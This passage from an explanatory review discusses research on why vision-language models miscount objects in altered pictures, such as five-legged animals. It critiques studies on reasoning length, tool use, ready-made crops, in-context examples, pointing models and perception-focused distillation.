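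They conclude that overthinking harms accuracy. But the models decided for themselves how long to reason, and they may have reasoned longest about the pictures they found hardest. If so, accuracy would fall at the long end even if every extra step helped. The rise is open to the same doubt, since questions that prompt some reasoning may differ from those that prompt none. (o3 used no reasoning at all on 36.1% of the questions.)

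Comparing results on the same questions with thinking on and off is a fairer test. In the earlier experiments, turning thinking on gained more than ten points on HoloCount's general counting questions but less than four on CounterCount's altered pictures. Thinking seems to help more with counting in general than with avoiding the expected number when the picture shows a different one.

### A model that rarely picked up its tools

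A model with tools can write a short program that crops or enlarges part of the picture and then examine the result. Vo and colleagues gave their questions to o4-mini in ChatGPT, where it could do this, and compared its answers with those of o4-mini without tools.

Accuracy rose only from 23.18% to 25.08%, and the model used its tools on just 29.66% of the questions. These are some of the results:

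| Domain | Used tools | Right when it used them | Right overall, with tools available | Right overall, without tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 39.56% | 8.33% | 3.30% | 0% |
| Logos | 10.87% | 68.75% | 15.63% | 13.24% |
| Chess and xiangqi pieces | 37.50% | 75.00% | 51.04% | 53.12% |
| Patterned grids | 47.32% | 19.23% | 17.86% | 21.43% |
| **Mean of all seven domains** | **29.66%** | **51.59%** | **25.08%** | **23.18%** |

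Vo and colleagues found that the model was right about half the time when it used tools. They conclude that the tools work well and that overconfidence keeps the model from using them. The chess results cast doubt on how well the tools work. The model got 75% of the chess questions right when it used tools, but its overall chess accuracy was slightly lower with tools available than without them. It may have used tools mostly on questions it would have answered correctly anyway.

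Using tools more often wouldn't have been enough on the animal questions either. The model used tools on four in ten of them and still got 92% of those wrong.

Tools appear to help more when the model has no familiar number to repeat. Vo and colleagues cite an OpenAI report that o3 and o4-mini reached 90% with tools on BlindTest, a set of questions about simple shapes. Earlier models had scored about 58%. Newer models also had access to Python when they scored high on BabyVision, but nobody has published their scores without it.

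### Ready-made crops and enlargements

A model may fail to benefit from a tool because it doesn't use it, or because the result doesn't help. Sun and colleagues tested whether the result helps with PriVE-Tools, an extension of their benchmark that gives the model the result directly instead of letting it choose whether to use the tool. The model receives a crop, an enlargement or a picture with a box around the relevant part, without any label or hint about the answer.

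Averaged over five domains, the better of the two aids raised accuracy for both closed models, by 4.5 points for GPT-5 (with crops) and 11.8 points for Claude Sonnet 4 (with enlargements). For the six open models, even the better aid changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +0.5 points. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit because the researchers picked the better aid for each model after seeing the results.

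Counting didn't improve. Averaged over the models, the most successful aid lowered counting accuracy by 3.1 points and slightly increased the share of expected answers. Crops did improve accuracy on the colours and other attributes of common objects by 4.4 points.

The researchers placed each crop around the right part of the picture, which a model working alone would first have to find. If such a crop doesn't help a model count wings, the model probably isn't failing for lack of visible detail. This agrees with the finding that tripling the size of the counterfactual images hardly helped. Vo and colleagues expected accurate cropping to improve counting a great deal because removing the background had done so, but a crop of a bird's wings may still look very much like a bird.

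These results come from models released in 2025 that used little or no reasoning. They don't show how well GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would do if they chose their own crops and counted the objects with a program.

### Do models use the pictures they produce?

Some systems let a model draw on the picture as it reasons, for example by adding a line to a diagram or highlighting an object. Yan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *See2Think*, tested whether the resulting pictures affect the answer. They gave four models 1,200 questions under four conditions:

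| Model | Reasons in text only | Plans edits, but nobody draws them | Receives the edited picture | Receives a misleading picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2% | 48.0% | 44.6% | 42.3% |
| o3 | 43.5% | 40.8% | 43.8% | 39.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.0% | 58.2% | 56.2% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 38.7% | 37.2% | 35.7% | 34.8% |

Only o3 did better with the edited pictures than with text alone, by just 0.3 points. But all four models did worse when the pictures were misleading, so they did use the pictures. The drop was largest for questions about three-dimensional scenes, where average accuracy fell from 63.6% to 50.0%.

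The drawing was a major problem. A separate program carried out the edits, and a language model graded them. For every model, the choice of edit scored an average of at least 0.96 out of 1, but the execution scored only about 0.6. A slightly misplaced line can ruin a geometry problem, and GPT-5.5's geometry score fell from 81% with text alone to 46% with the edited diagrams, lower than the 55% it got with deliberately misleading ones.

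Yan and colleagues also report that misleading pictures changed between 33% and 54% of answers, depending on the model. These figures overstate the pictures' influence, because some answers would have changed on a second try without them. The weak results for edited pictures shouldn't count against cropping by code, because cropping doesn't require redrawing the picture.

### Two examples or thirty-two

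Examples in the prompt can help a model apply a correction to the next image. The user shows the model several pictures with questions and correct answers, then asks about a new picture, without changing the model's parameters.

Vo and colleagues gave two models a pair of labeled examples, a normal four-legged animal and a five-legged one. The examples helped one of the models, although the paper reports that they don't help. GPT-4.1's accuracy on the altered animals rose from 9.52% to 25.27%, while o4-mini's rose only from 0.18% to 1.84%, and some of o4-mini's replies expressed doubt about the examples' labels. Adding that someone had verified the labels made little difference to either model.

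Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, gave models up to 32 examples in the prompt. They tested models on counting legs, naming colours, naming shapes, judging which way an object faces and judging where one object is relative to another. Where possible, each prompt contained every possible answer equally often and as many normal pictures as altered ones, so a model couldn't gain just by repeating the most common answer in the examples.

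This is how 16 examples changed the accuracy of two large Qwen3-VL models, in percentage points:

| Model | Altered pictures, all tasks | Normal pictures, all tasks | Altered pictures, counting | Normal pictures, counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B | +15.1 | −1.6 | +32.6 | −7.0 |
| 235B | +27.2 | +2.9 | +29.4 | −6.3 |

If the examples had only taught the models how to format an answer, accuracy should have risen about as much on normal pictures as on altered ones. The models might also have learned to avoid the usual number whatever the picture showed. Accuracy on normal animals fell by six or seven points, which suggests that this happened to some extent, but the gains on altered animals were more than four times as large.

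Four other model families also improved with 16 examples. Smaller Qwen models gained less. Their accuracy was almost the same whether or not the examples had the right answers, so the models apparently learned little from the examples.

### Why the two studies disagree

The number and balance of the examples probably explain part of the difference. In the larger study, accuracy kept rising with more examples, and the largest models were still improving between 16 and 32 examples. Two examples are also too few to show a model that any number of legs is possible.

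Wang and colleagues found that examples helped less when the right answer was four or five, and most of the altered animals in the older study had five legs. GPT-4.1 may also have copied "five" from the example, a possibility that the warning in the older study raises too.

The remaining difference is which model was tested. Nobody has given o4-mini 16 balanced examples, so its tendency to discount the labels may be specific to that model or may go away with more examples.

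Wang and colleagues also looked at what the examples change inside the models. They sorted the visual tokens into two groups by the words the tokens resemble. For an image of a three-legged peacock, one group resembled "peacock" and the other "leg". With examples in the prompt, the models gave less attention to the "peacock" tokens and more to the "leg" tokens.

They then blocked the tokens that supported the usual answer, without giving any examples. Counting accuracy rose from 40.9% to 58.8% for Gemma-4-31B and by 14.2 points for Qwen3-VL-32B. Blocking the same number of other tokens at random helped less. This is good evidence that recognising the animal causes some of the errors, as the override account predicts.

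Examples can't replace an ability that the model lacks. In a test with 8 to 16 simple shapes, which have no usual number, 16 examples had mixed effects and lowered accuracy for 10 and 15 shapes.

The examples also use many visual tokens, about 33,000 for 32 pictures of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels in Qwen3-VL. The correction disappears when the conversation ends. The examples in the main tests always came from the same task as the question, so the study shows that examples of one altered animal can help with another, but it doesn't test whether pictures of five-legged dogs would help with a four-striped shoe.

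### Models trained to point

Training can make a correction permanent, but the model may learn only the kind of picture it was trained on. Two models trained on SpookyBench's hidden shapes still recognised no new ones, and models with extra spatial training lost much of their advantage when researchers rebuilt the benchmark.

Models trained to count offer a more encouraging case. Moondream and two versions of Molmo learned to mark the position of each object they count. When Moondream counts, it returns only a list of points, and software counts the points, so it can't recite "four" without also marking four places. Vo and colleagues compared these three models with the five general ones:

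| Domain | Five general models | Three pointing models |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 2.12% | 56.35% |
| Logos | 6.13% | 15.22% |
| Flags | 9.25% | 50.28% |
| Chess and xiangqi pieces | 26.25% | 32.06% |
| Game boards | 2.26% | 38.69% |
| Optical illusions | 50.87% | 53.37% |
| Patterned grids | 22.44% | 6.15% |
| **Mean** | **17.05%** | **36.02%** |

The pointing models were more accurate on average and gave the expected answer less than half as often (34.5% against 75.7%). Size made little difference. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, scored 33.27%, and the largest, with 72 billion, scored 36.39%.

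The pointing models did far better than the general models on animals, flags and boards, but worse on the patterned grids, where they had to count the shapes in one particular cell. They also weren't much better than guessing on illusions, which don't require counting. Because the two groups of models differ in many other ways, this comparison can't show how much of the gain comes from pointing. Testing the same models before and after their counting training would show how much pointing contributes.

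### Training aimed at perception

Training that rewards only right answers doesn't distinguish between misreading the picture and reasoning badly. In *Correcting What You Cannot See*, Xiong, Xue and Lin (2026) tried to correct perception specifically. They used distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher".

The student first describes the picture and then reasons from its description. For each problem it writes two descriptions and makes four attempts at a solution from each. The researchers then estimate how much each description needs correcting:

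need for correction = (1 − share of attempts that succeed) × disagreement with the teacher

Disagreement runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much less probability the teacher assigns to the student's description than the student does. If one in four attempts succeeds, the failure rate is 0.75. With a disagreement of 0.8, the need for correction is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, and training pulls the description strongly towards the teacher's. With a disagreement of 0.1, the need for correction is 0.075. The description is then probably fine and the problem hard, so training changes the description little.

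This method fails when the teacher makes the same visual mistake as the student, because their outputs then match and the mistake gets no extra correction. For example, if the teacher also reports four legs on a five-legged dog, it would do little to correct the student.

Both students trained on a single set of geometry problems, Geo3K. These are their gains over the untrained versions, in percentage points:

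| Student | Geo3K | Four other mathematics benchmarks | Three more distant benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | +20.8 | +4.8 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +17.7 | +3.5 | +0.9 |

**The gains shrank quickly as the tests became less like the training problems.** On LogicVista, one of the less similar benchmarks, the smaller student model's score fell from 45.2% to 42.9%.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from better perception, because all eight benchmarks require reasoning and the method both corrects descriptions and rewards good reasoning. The 2B model averaged 42.1% over the eight benchmarks before training, 46.6% when trained only with rewards for right answers, without a teacher, and 47.3% with the full method. Xiong and colleagues found that targeting the correction helped. When they corrected every description equally strongly, the average on six benchmarks other than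 Geo3K fell from 49.3% to 47.1%. But each result comes from a single trained model, so differences of a point or two could be due to chance.
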